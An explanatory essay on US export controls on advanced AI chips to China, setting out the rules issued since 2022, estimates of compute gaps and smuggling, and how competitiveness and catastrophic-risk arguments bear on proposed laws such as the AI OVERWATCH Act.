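# Catastrophic risk and competitiveness as arguments in the US debate over AI chip export controls

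## The chip controls and the two kinds of argument about them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that developers use to build and run large AI models. The executive branch writes the restrictions, and under two presidents it has tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again. Congress is now deciding whether to put stricter limits into law, possibly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which members often attach other measures. People on every side argue from the fear that China will overtake the United States in military or economic power, the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe whoever builds it, or both.

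### AI chips and compute

The processors at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that they are used for training, in which a developer builds a model by processing vast datasets, and for inference, in which the finished model produces outputs for users. Both use compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the models a country can train and the number of people who can use them.

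Developers want more compute because it has reliably given them better models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reviews the evidence for scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its developer adds training compute and data. Caputo also reports doubts about whether this pattern will continue. By early 2025 several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, perhaps because good training text was running short, and some were turning to models that use more compute to reason when answering. Caputo counts the US chip controls among the policies that rely on the older pattern. These doubts look like a stronger objection to laws based only on training compute than to chip controls, since a model that reasons for longer needs chips to do so.

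Regulators measure a chip mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. Three Nvidia products come up constantly in the American debate. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits then in force so that it could keep selling in China. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and the top Blackwell chips are more powerful still.

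### How an export licence works

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a good or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, sets the rules for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

How strict an export control is depends on whether a shipment needs a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) settled both for China. It added advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to the list of controlled goods and required a licence to send them to China. It also put most applications under a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. The exporter, not the Chinese buyer, applies for the licence.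 Moving an exported chip to another country, or to a new holder in the same country, can also require a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out most clearly what an applicant has to show. It moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the country, though it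 may test only a sample. BIS and reviewing agencies then approve or refuse the application. BIS expected the change to lead to about 100 more applications a year.

Much of this depends on the exporter's certifications about what a buyer will do inside China. Khawam reports that Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, see "significant verification challenges" in these certifications.

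Congress has no vote on these decisions. The Constitution gives it the power to regulate foreign commerce, but it has delegated control of exports to the executive through ECRA and earlier statutes. In early December 2026, a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described the Commerce Department's authority to allow or block chip exports as broad and free of congressional input. BIS can change the rules without first giving notice and inviting public comment.

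For major arms sales, by contrast, the Arms Export Control Act requires the executive to notify Congress in advance, normally by 30 days, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop the sale. By Khawam's count, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, but none has blocked a sale, because the president can veto them. The procedure does bring decisions into public view, and it gives committees time to bargain before the formal review period starts. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several pending bills, would extend the procedure to chips.

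### What the executive has decided since 2022

Several later rules respond to ways around the earlier ones. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security released two rules to reinforce the 2022 controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the new text required a licence for chips sent to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not expressly cover rental, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, a practice called remote access.

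The Biden administration's last move was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that in the same month BIS, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

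The Trump administration reversed its policy on chip sales to China within a year. It banned the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and announced in December that it would permit the much stronger H200 and AMD's MI325X. The January 2026 rule put the December decision into effect, but only for buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. Few sales have followed so far. The US government attached conditions that slowed shipments, and the Chinese government told its large technology companies to pause their orders. The Standard cites an August 2026 statement from Nvidia that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero.

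The rental gap closed, at least on paper, in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exemption. A separate worldwide provision requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, equates that threshold to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

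The November rule's legal basis is less settled than that of the earlier rules. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over the practice, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The executive branch was not united either. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to announce about its own regulation.

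| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced chips sent to China, mostly with a presumption of denial | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | Reinforcing rules, which also reach chips sent elsewhere for companies with headquarters in China | Tighter | National Law Review |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and caps | Tighter on paper, never enforced | Digital Policy Alert |
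| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales to China | Tighter | Khawam |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it | Looser | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | Reversal of the H20 ban | Looser | Khawam |
| December 2025 | Announcement that H200 and MI325X sales to China may go ahead | Looser | Khawam |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
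| 19 November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Morrison Foerster |

### Four questions for telling the arguments apart

A framing is the choice of which harm, which culprit and which remedy an argument puts first. Two members of Congress can vote for the same bill under different framings, so a vote does not reveal one. It helps to ask what harm the speaker fears, who causes it, what part chips play, and what remedy follows. Take two invented sentences:

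- **The army sentence:** "Congress should bar the sale of Blackwell chips to China, because the Chinese army would use them to catch up with ours."
- **The runaway sentence:** "Congress should make the owners of every large stock of AI chips report what they train, because any developer could build a system that it cannot stop."

| Question | Army sentence | Runaway sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | American forces lose their advantage | An AI system causes mass harm and nobody can shut it down |
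| Who causes it? | The Chinese state | Any developer, American ones included |
| What part do chips play? | They give a rival an ability it lacks | They make the dangerous training run possible |
| What remedy? | Deny chips to one country | Supervise large amounts of compute everywhere |

The army sentence is an example of the competitiveness framing, in which the argument rests on the relative military or economic position of the United States and China. The runaway sentence belongs to the catastrophic-risk framing, in which the argument rests on the danger of AI causing mass harm, through misuse or loss of control, whoever builds it. A quick way to tell them apart is to imagine the chips in a British laboratory instead of a Chinese one, which removes the worry about the army but not the worry about the runaway system.

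Real statements seldom fit one kind of argument exactly, but many are easy to classify. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He called China "our foremost enemy" and expected the rule to "help protect America's lead in the AI race". His concern is the lead, meaning the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, and he sees a single foreign government as the threat to it.

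Each kind of argument covers two worries. For competitiveness, the military worry is about what armed forces and intelligence services can do with AI, and the economic worry is about revenue, market share and whose chips the world's AI systems run on. These two worries can support opposite decisions about the same shipment, which may earn an American company billions of dollars and also strengthen the Chinese army.

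In the catastrophic arguments, misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause mass harm. Caputo lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks among the dangers that concern regulators of advanced AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Its extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future. Keeping chips from a government or group that would misuse AI reduces the danger of misuse, but a ban on sales to China does nothing to prevent a developer in California from losing control of its own system.

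Arguments that mix the two framings are harder to classify. Some people want an American lead because they think it would give American developers time to be cautious. This sounds like Moolenaar's argument, but it belongs with the catastrophic-risk framing because the lead is a means of avoiding a catastrophe. Conversely, the October 2022 rule cites weapons of mass destruction but belongs with the competitiveness framing, because its concern is the Chinese military's weapons and would not extend to another country's laboratory.

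### Each framing can support or oppose controls

A speaker's framing does not determine whether they support the controls. The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule, as Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reported it, was largely between people who all wanted the United States ahead of China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House select committee, wanted limits because Beijing sought the best chips for "military modernization" and surveillance. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, warned that "draconian restrictions" would cede ground to China, and Nvidia predicted that the rule would "only weaken America's global competitiveness". David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, later made a similar case for sales to China itself, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export bans to give China a reason to build its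 own.

So both sides appeal to competitiveness. Supporters of controls want to deny rivals the capability that chips provide, while opponents want US companies to keep their share of the chip market.

People who fear catastrophe also disagree about the controls. Some may favour them because dangerous training runs need large stocks of chips, and a few known owners are easier to supervise than many. Others may oppose them because they think controls deepen hostility between the two governments that would have to agree on any limits, or push China towards chips that American rules cannot reach. If any developer could cause a catastrophe, the argument for restricting China alone also needs a premise that the competitiveness argument does not, perhaps that Chinese developers take less care, or that fewer developers at the frontier means fewer chances of an accident.

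### Why "national security" does not identify a framing

People on all sides of the debate cite national security, which Krishnamoorthi told Semafor "is a concern for all of us". BIS cited it in October 2022 to restrict chip exports to China and again in January 2026 to relax the restrictions, the second time for the sake of American leadership in AI. An engineered pandemic or an AI system out of control would also threaten national security, and would threaten China's just as much. A speaker who gives only that reason has therefore answered none of the four questions. The useful evidence is whatever the speaker goes on to mention, such as a named rival, a lost market, a pathogen or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

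"Super intelligence" has become nearly as unhelpful. In the debate about catastrophe it means AI far more capable than people, but the November 2026 rule uses it for AI in general. The rule exempts computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers, and its definition, quoted by Holland & Knight, calls them "SI tools", where SI is short for super intelligence. The term's appearance in a rule therefore doesn't show that the drafters were worried about losing control of AI.

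## Restricting chips to keep a military and economic lead

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, or CFR, the United States has tried since 2022 to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI. Supporters of that policy expect the country with the stronger AI to have the stronger army and economy as well. Krishnamoorthi told Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that selling China the most powerful chips without restriction meant "handing them the tools to beat us economically and militarily". The argument has four premises:

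1. Compute largely determines how capable a country's AI is and how widely the country can use it.
2. More capable and more widely used AI brings military and economic power.
3. China cannot soon replace American chips with its own.
4. The United States can enforce the controls well enough to keep most of the chips out of Chinese hands.

If all four hold, selling China fewer chips leaves it weaker relative to the United States. They can have exceptions. The argument would still work if China smuggled some chips and made others, as long as its total supply stayed well below the American supply.

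### Whether more compute means better AI

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, defended the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote for CFR soon after the Trump administration announced the H200 sales. He writes that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Developers also need chips for research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running the models it released. A country short of chips can therefore also try out fewer new ideas.

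McGuire thinks compute is the only American advantage, and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, chips are the obvious thing to restrict. But China could use its strengths in these other areas to make up for a shortage of chips, and its developers seem to have done so. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models in early 2025 despite the controls, and opponents have cited it ever since as proof that compute matters less than Washington believes.

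Supporters have two good replies. The first is that DeepSeek had American chips, so its success does not show what a company can do without them. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes part of that success to failures in how the United States carried out the earlier controls. The second is that Chinese developers say they are short of compute. McGuire says DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) quotes Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba, in support of tighter controls. Lin said that American compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours". Developers who want Beijing to let them import chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review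 of the Chinese debate over the H200, finds that authoritative Chinese commentary openly admits it too.

The other reply, made in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that the real American advantage is the number of AI "workers" the country's compute can support, rather than the quality of its best model. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many copies or let each copy reason for longer. This seems to me the stronger reply, but it changes the claim to one that the controls would give the United States more AI than China, though not necessarily better AI. Only some military and economic uses depend on quantity.

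### How large the compute gap is

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated processing power. The research institute Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate where the chips have gone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, about seven times as much as China, which has about 10%, including chips it makes itself.

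The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. This estimate is the main support for the premise that China cannot soon replace American chips. McGuire reached a similar figure a year earlier, even after doubling the highest public estimates of Huawei's output. He was arguing for the controls, so agreement from Epoch AI, which was not, makes the figure more credible.

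The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours restrictions, has published the most detailed forecast of how chip sales to China would affect the US lead in AI compute. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the AI compute each country would gain from chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited sales of the H200, a Hopper chip made by Nvidia, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

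These ranges are wide because it is uncertain how developers will use the chips and how many China would buy. Newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while the H200 needs at least 8 bits. The American advantage is larger if developers learn to use the 4-bit mode at scale, which IFP did not think they had done by December 2025. For Chinese purchases, IFP ran nine scenarios, in which the Chinese government paid up to $15 billion in subsidies and Chinese buyers also smuggled in some Blackwells. In some scenarios, production for China reduced the supply of chips to American customers.

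If Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026, as McGuire's forecast assumes, China would gain more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. It would still be far behind the rest of the world. Those chips would be only about 9% of Nvidia's output by computing power, and even with Huawei's production added, the rest of the world would receive about seven times as much of the two companies' new compute as China.

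| Estimate | What it compares | Without American sales | With American sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, December 2025 | New compute in 2026, United States against China | 21 to 49 times as much | 1.2 to 6.7 times as much, with unlimited H200s |
| McGuire, December 2025 | New compute in 2026, China against Nvidia | Huawei makes at most 4% of Nvidia's output | Three million H200s add about 9% of Nvidia's output |
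| Epoch AI, September 2026 | New compute in 2026, Huawei against Nvidia | Less than 4% | No estimate |

Actual sales have been much smaller than either forecast allowed for. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department cleared 879,868 AI chips for Chinese buyers from December 2025 to May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* relayed a Reuters report that about ten companies had clearance to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any at the time. Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

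Some people who accept the compute premise still see little danger in selling the H200. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that selling this older chip does not squander the American lead, because Nvidia has moved on to Blackwell. IFP counters that a developer can make up for weaker chips by buying more. It calculates that a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money, and it notes that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on Hopper chips. This argument weakens with time, because IFP expected Hopper chips to stay useful for training leading models only through 2026, though the H200 might last longer.

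### How AI could add to economic and military power

On the economic side, the Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which more chips lead to better AI products, which bring in more revenue for companies to spend on further research. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which he attributes mainly to the Chinese companies' lack of chips. Weaker demand or scarcer capital in China could also explain part of the spending gap, in which case more chips would close less of it than he expects.

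The military route is easier to assess one use at a time:

- **Command and control:** Officers could use AI to combine satellite images, radar tracks and field reports, then suggest targets or troop movements faster than a human staff could. In a war this would take many chips running at once.
- **Surveillance:** An intelligence service could search video, phone calls and messages for particular people or patterns. The more material it collects, the more compute it needs.
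- **Cyber operations:** Hackers could have AI systems look for flaws in an enemy's software and write the code to exploit them. More chips would let them attack more targets in parallel.
- **Weapons design:** Engineers could simulate airflow, materials or explosions before building anything. Some of these simulations run on AI chips without using an AI model at all.

Members of Congress regularly make such claims. Representative Keith Self, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), said that the chips used to train leading models "can just as easily power military targeting, mass surveillance, and cyber operations". His claim about what the chips can do is plausible, but the announcement names no Chinese unit, contract or weapon that uses them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*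 points out that large quantities of older chips could also serve military systems and intelligence analysis.

The buyers that Washington has cleared are civilian companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Their purchases serve the armed forces only if the Chinese state can direct how they use their chips, or can use their models and data centres itself. There is evidence that the state has this kind of influence. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders, and IFP reports that the Communist Party made DeepSeek work with Huawei chips, which caused a training run to fail. These cases show that the government can override a company's commercial judgement about chips, but not that the army has used any company's chips. Mast's export records can't settle that question either, because an approval doesn't record what the buyer later runs.

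The Chinese military needs far fewer chips than the whole economy, and Beijing could give it priority for the hundreds of thousands that Huawei makes each year. Controls on American chips therefore probably cannot deny the military a modest supply. They can make supplying it harder on Chinese companies, since each Huawei chip that goes to the military is one that DeepSeek or Alibaba cannot have. They may also slow the civilian developers whose models the military would want to adapt. The military case for controls is therefore more convincing for uses that need enormous amounts of compute than for those that a few thousand chips could handle.

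### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained American chips despite the controls by smuggling them, buying them through subsidiaries abroad and renting them. The best estimates are for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

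Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000.

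The agreement is encouraging, but much of the total depends on guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, neither fully proven. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

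The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This offers only limited confirmation of Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI based its resale model partly on the CNAS one. Trade records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. According to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had reached China.

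Purchases by overseas subsidiaries are harder to count, and exporters could argue that they were legal. When the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Commerce Department did not clarify whether sales to Chinese companies abroad still needed a licence, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). It issued guidance to close this gap only a year later, and let companies keep using the chips they had already bought. A single anonymous industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have been sold this way (investingLive, *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows*, 2026). McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence of any large Chinese-owned AI data centre abroad, but said after the guidance came out that Chinese companies had probably been buying Blackwells at scale through their subsidiaries.

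The smuggling estimates also exclude rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. Chinese customers could be using at most that many, and may be using far fewer. The November 2026 rule should reduce their use if BIS can enforce it. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*.

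Supporters can accept most of this and still defend the controls. Even the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would be only about 7% of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, so Chinese developers get less for their money. CSIS expects controls to slow and disrupt Chinese efforts at best, and by that standard they seem to be working. They fall well short if the aim is to keep all American chips from the Chinese military, which could meet many of its needs with a small share of the chips already being smuggled in.

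### The scarcity argument

Some supporters of controls also argue that each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers. This would hurt the United States even if China did nothing harmful with the chip. FDD Action, an advocacy group, writes that American companies "should not have to wait in line behind customers in countries of concern". The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports to adversaries do not reduce supply at home. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American companies the right to buy first.

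For the argument to work, four things must be true:

- Nvidia cannot simply make more chips to meet the extra demand.
- Chips for China use manufacturing capacity or parts that chips for American customers also need.
- American customers would buy the additional chips at the going price.
- Nvidia would sell those chips to Americans and not to buyers in other countries.

Some evidence supports the first three. IFP says that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same high-bandwidth memory, processor manufacturing and packaging capacity, and McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. The argument is weaker for chips that Nvidia has already made and cannot sell at home. It also weakens over several years, because manufacturers can expand, perhaps with revenue from China.

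The January 2026 rule makes exporters certify that their sales will not cause a shortage, but IFP points out that BIS provided no method for checking this. A company that checked only its order book could find no delay, while a regulator who checked memory supplies might find that the same sale had displaced thousands of Blackwells. IFP estimates that the rule could allow up to one million chips into China.

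Chip scarcity adds only a little to the argument for restricting sales to keep a lead. Suppose the United States would gain 20 units of compute in a year and China one, and Nvidia then sells China two more. If Nvidia makes extra chips for the sale, the ratio falls from 20 to one to about seven to one. If it diverts the chips from American customers, the ratio falls to six to one. Nearly all of the change comes from China's gain, because two units are a small share of the American total.

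The scarcity argument also applies to exports to any country, not just China. A chip sold to Britain or the United Arab Emirates is as unavailable to a buyer in Texas as one sold to China, yet the AI OVERWATCH Act would speed up exports to allies. Its sponsors evidently think some foreign sales are worth making even if they leave fewer chips for American buyers. They treat sales to China differently because it is a rival, so in practice the scarcity argument depends on the case for keeping a lead.

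### The comparison with arms sales

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act say that Congress should review chip exports as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976. Mast's committee argues that technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight. The bill may soon become law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes people familiar with the talks as saying that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include it in the final NDAA.

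The comparison between chip exports and arms sales works best as an argument about who should decide. The executive may want to approve either kind of sale for commercial or diplomatic reasons, and the military consequences may last long after the deal. The arms-sale procedure gives Congress publicity and time to bargain, which would be useful for chips too, even if members never blocked a sale.

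The comparison with arms sales fits the goods themselves less well. A missile has few peaceful uses, and the buyer is usually a government whose purpose is plain. A company may use the same AI chips to recommend videos, design drugs and analyse satellite images in a single week. A member of Congress who reviews the sale can see the buyer's name and the number of chips, but not most of what the buyer will do with them. After delivery, the buyer can also rent the chips to users who never appear in the application.

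The danger from chips also builds up across many sales. One shipment of fighter aircraft can change a regional balance, whereas it would take many shipments of 10,000 H200s, perhaps a hundred, to make a great difference to China's total. Reviewing licences one at a time could therefore let through sales that each look acceptable but are harmful together. A yearly cap would address this more directly, and it fits the Carnegie Endowment's advice that the important question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

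Supporters can answer that the bill borrows a procedure from arms sales without treating every chip as a weapon. It covers only exports to six named adversaries, whereas Congress also reviews major arms sales to friendly countries. The bill would also require a national strategy on chip sales to adversaries before any exports went ahead. That strategy would include an assessment of China's own production, giving members a total to judge each licence against.

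## Selling chips to keep a commercial lead

Many opponents of the controls also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they measure its lead by how much of the world runs on American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an article by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, quotes David Sacks's test for proposed controls: "What maximizes our global market share?" Sacks feared that in five years the developing world would be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar case to the president and Congress.

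Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building on American hardware and software and will find it costly to switch. The sales also fund research that keeps American chips ahead of Chinese ones. In their view, a ban gives Huawei a large market without its main foreign competitor, and Huawei can use the profits to expand and then sell abroad. They add that burdensome rules for other countries would also help Huawei by giving those countries a reason to change supplier.

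Some supporters of controls also want the US to keep its commercial lead. In December 2025 Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, backed a bill to refuse licences for more powerful chips. He told reporters that it would ensure "the world's infrastructure is built on the American tech stack", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). He and Huang disagree about whether China should be one of the customers.

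### How software ties developers to Nvidia

AI developers usually write their code in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls on libraries of routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips. These routines are part of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and do not run on Huawei's chips. A company that switches to Huawei has to use Huawei's equivalents, rewrite any special routines its engineers made, and check that its models still train properly. It may also have to change how thousands of chips exchange data during training.

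Economists call it lock-in when costs like these keep a customer with a supplier. Lock-in grows with use. As more engineers learn CUDA, it becomes cheaper to start the next project on Nvidia chips, and fewer people are left to find and report faults in Huawei's software. A sale today could therefore affect which chips a company buys several years from now.

The tie is probably weaker for inference than for training, because a finished model needs fewer kinds of operation and a company can adapt it to a new chip once and then run it millions of times. Chinese officials seem to have drawn the same distinction. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA, cites a July 2026 story in The Information that Beijing would let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

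There is good evidence that Chinese developers still want Nvidia chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. But a high price shows only that chips are scarce. A company that could not get enough Huawei chips would bid for H200s even if its software ran equally well on both. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips is better evidence that switching from Nvidia to Huawei is difficult, though the failure may reflect the quality of Huawei's hardware as much as its software.

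To show that dependence lasts, researchers would need to see what Chinese developers choose when Nvidia and Huawei chips are available at similar prices and no government is pressing them. The lock-in would be real if most still chose Nvidia and the Huawei versions of their models kept arriving late or running slowly, but it would have mostly disappeared if they routinely released models that ran well on both from the first day. Nobody can run this test now, because Washington limits Nvidia's sales and Beijing favours Huawei.

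Even if Chinese companies depended heavily on US chips, the United States would gain limited leverage. It could threaten to cut off supplies, but each threat would give those companies another reason to switch suppliers, and the chips they already own would keep working. The sales also add to Chinese compute immediately, while the benefit of dependence comes later and only if Chinese companies don't switch in the meantime.

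### What happened when Washington allowed H200 sales

The Trump administration tried a version of this policy in January 2026, when it allowed sales of the H200 to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The administration also imposed a 25% tariff on eligible chips, which enter the United States from Taiwan before going on to China.

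Beijing then held the chips back. Officials told companies to pause their orders, but indicated by July that they might approve limited purchases, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. In August, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had taken deliveries, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

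Nvidia stopped the shipments soon afterwards. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause, but American politics may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls the same day.

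Opponents of the controls had expected Chinese customers to return once the US allowed sales. Many Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government would not let them buy freely, so the policy change did little to restore China's dependence on American chips or expose Huawei to competition. Opponents can reply that the change came too late, because Beijing had learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American supplies. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for selling now, because another change in American policy would not make supplies look more reliable. China's wish for its own chips also predates the controls, as it was already part of the Made in China 2025 industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015.

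Supporters of the controls had warned about much larger sales than took place. IFP's figure of up to one million chips and McGuire's of three million were estimates of what American policy might permit, so low sales do not prove them wrong. But both estimates left out how far Beijing might limit its own companies. The risk that supporters described remains, because Chinese officials could still admit the chips in Hong Kong. Those chips have nearly as much rated processing power as all the chips that, by Epoch AI's median estimate, were smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

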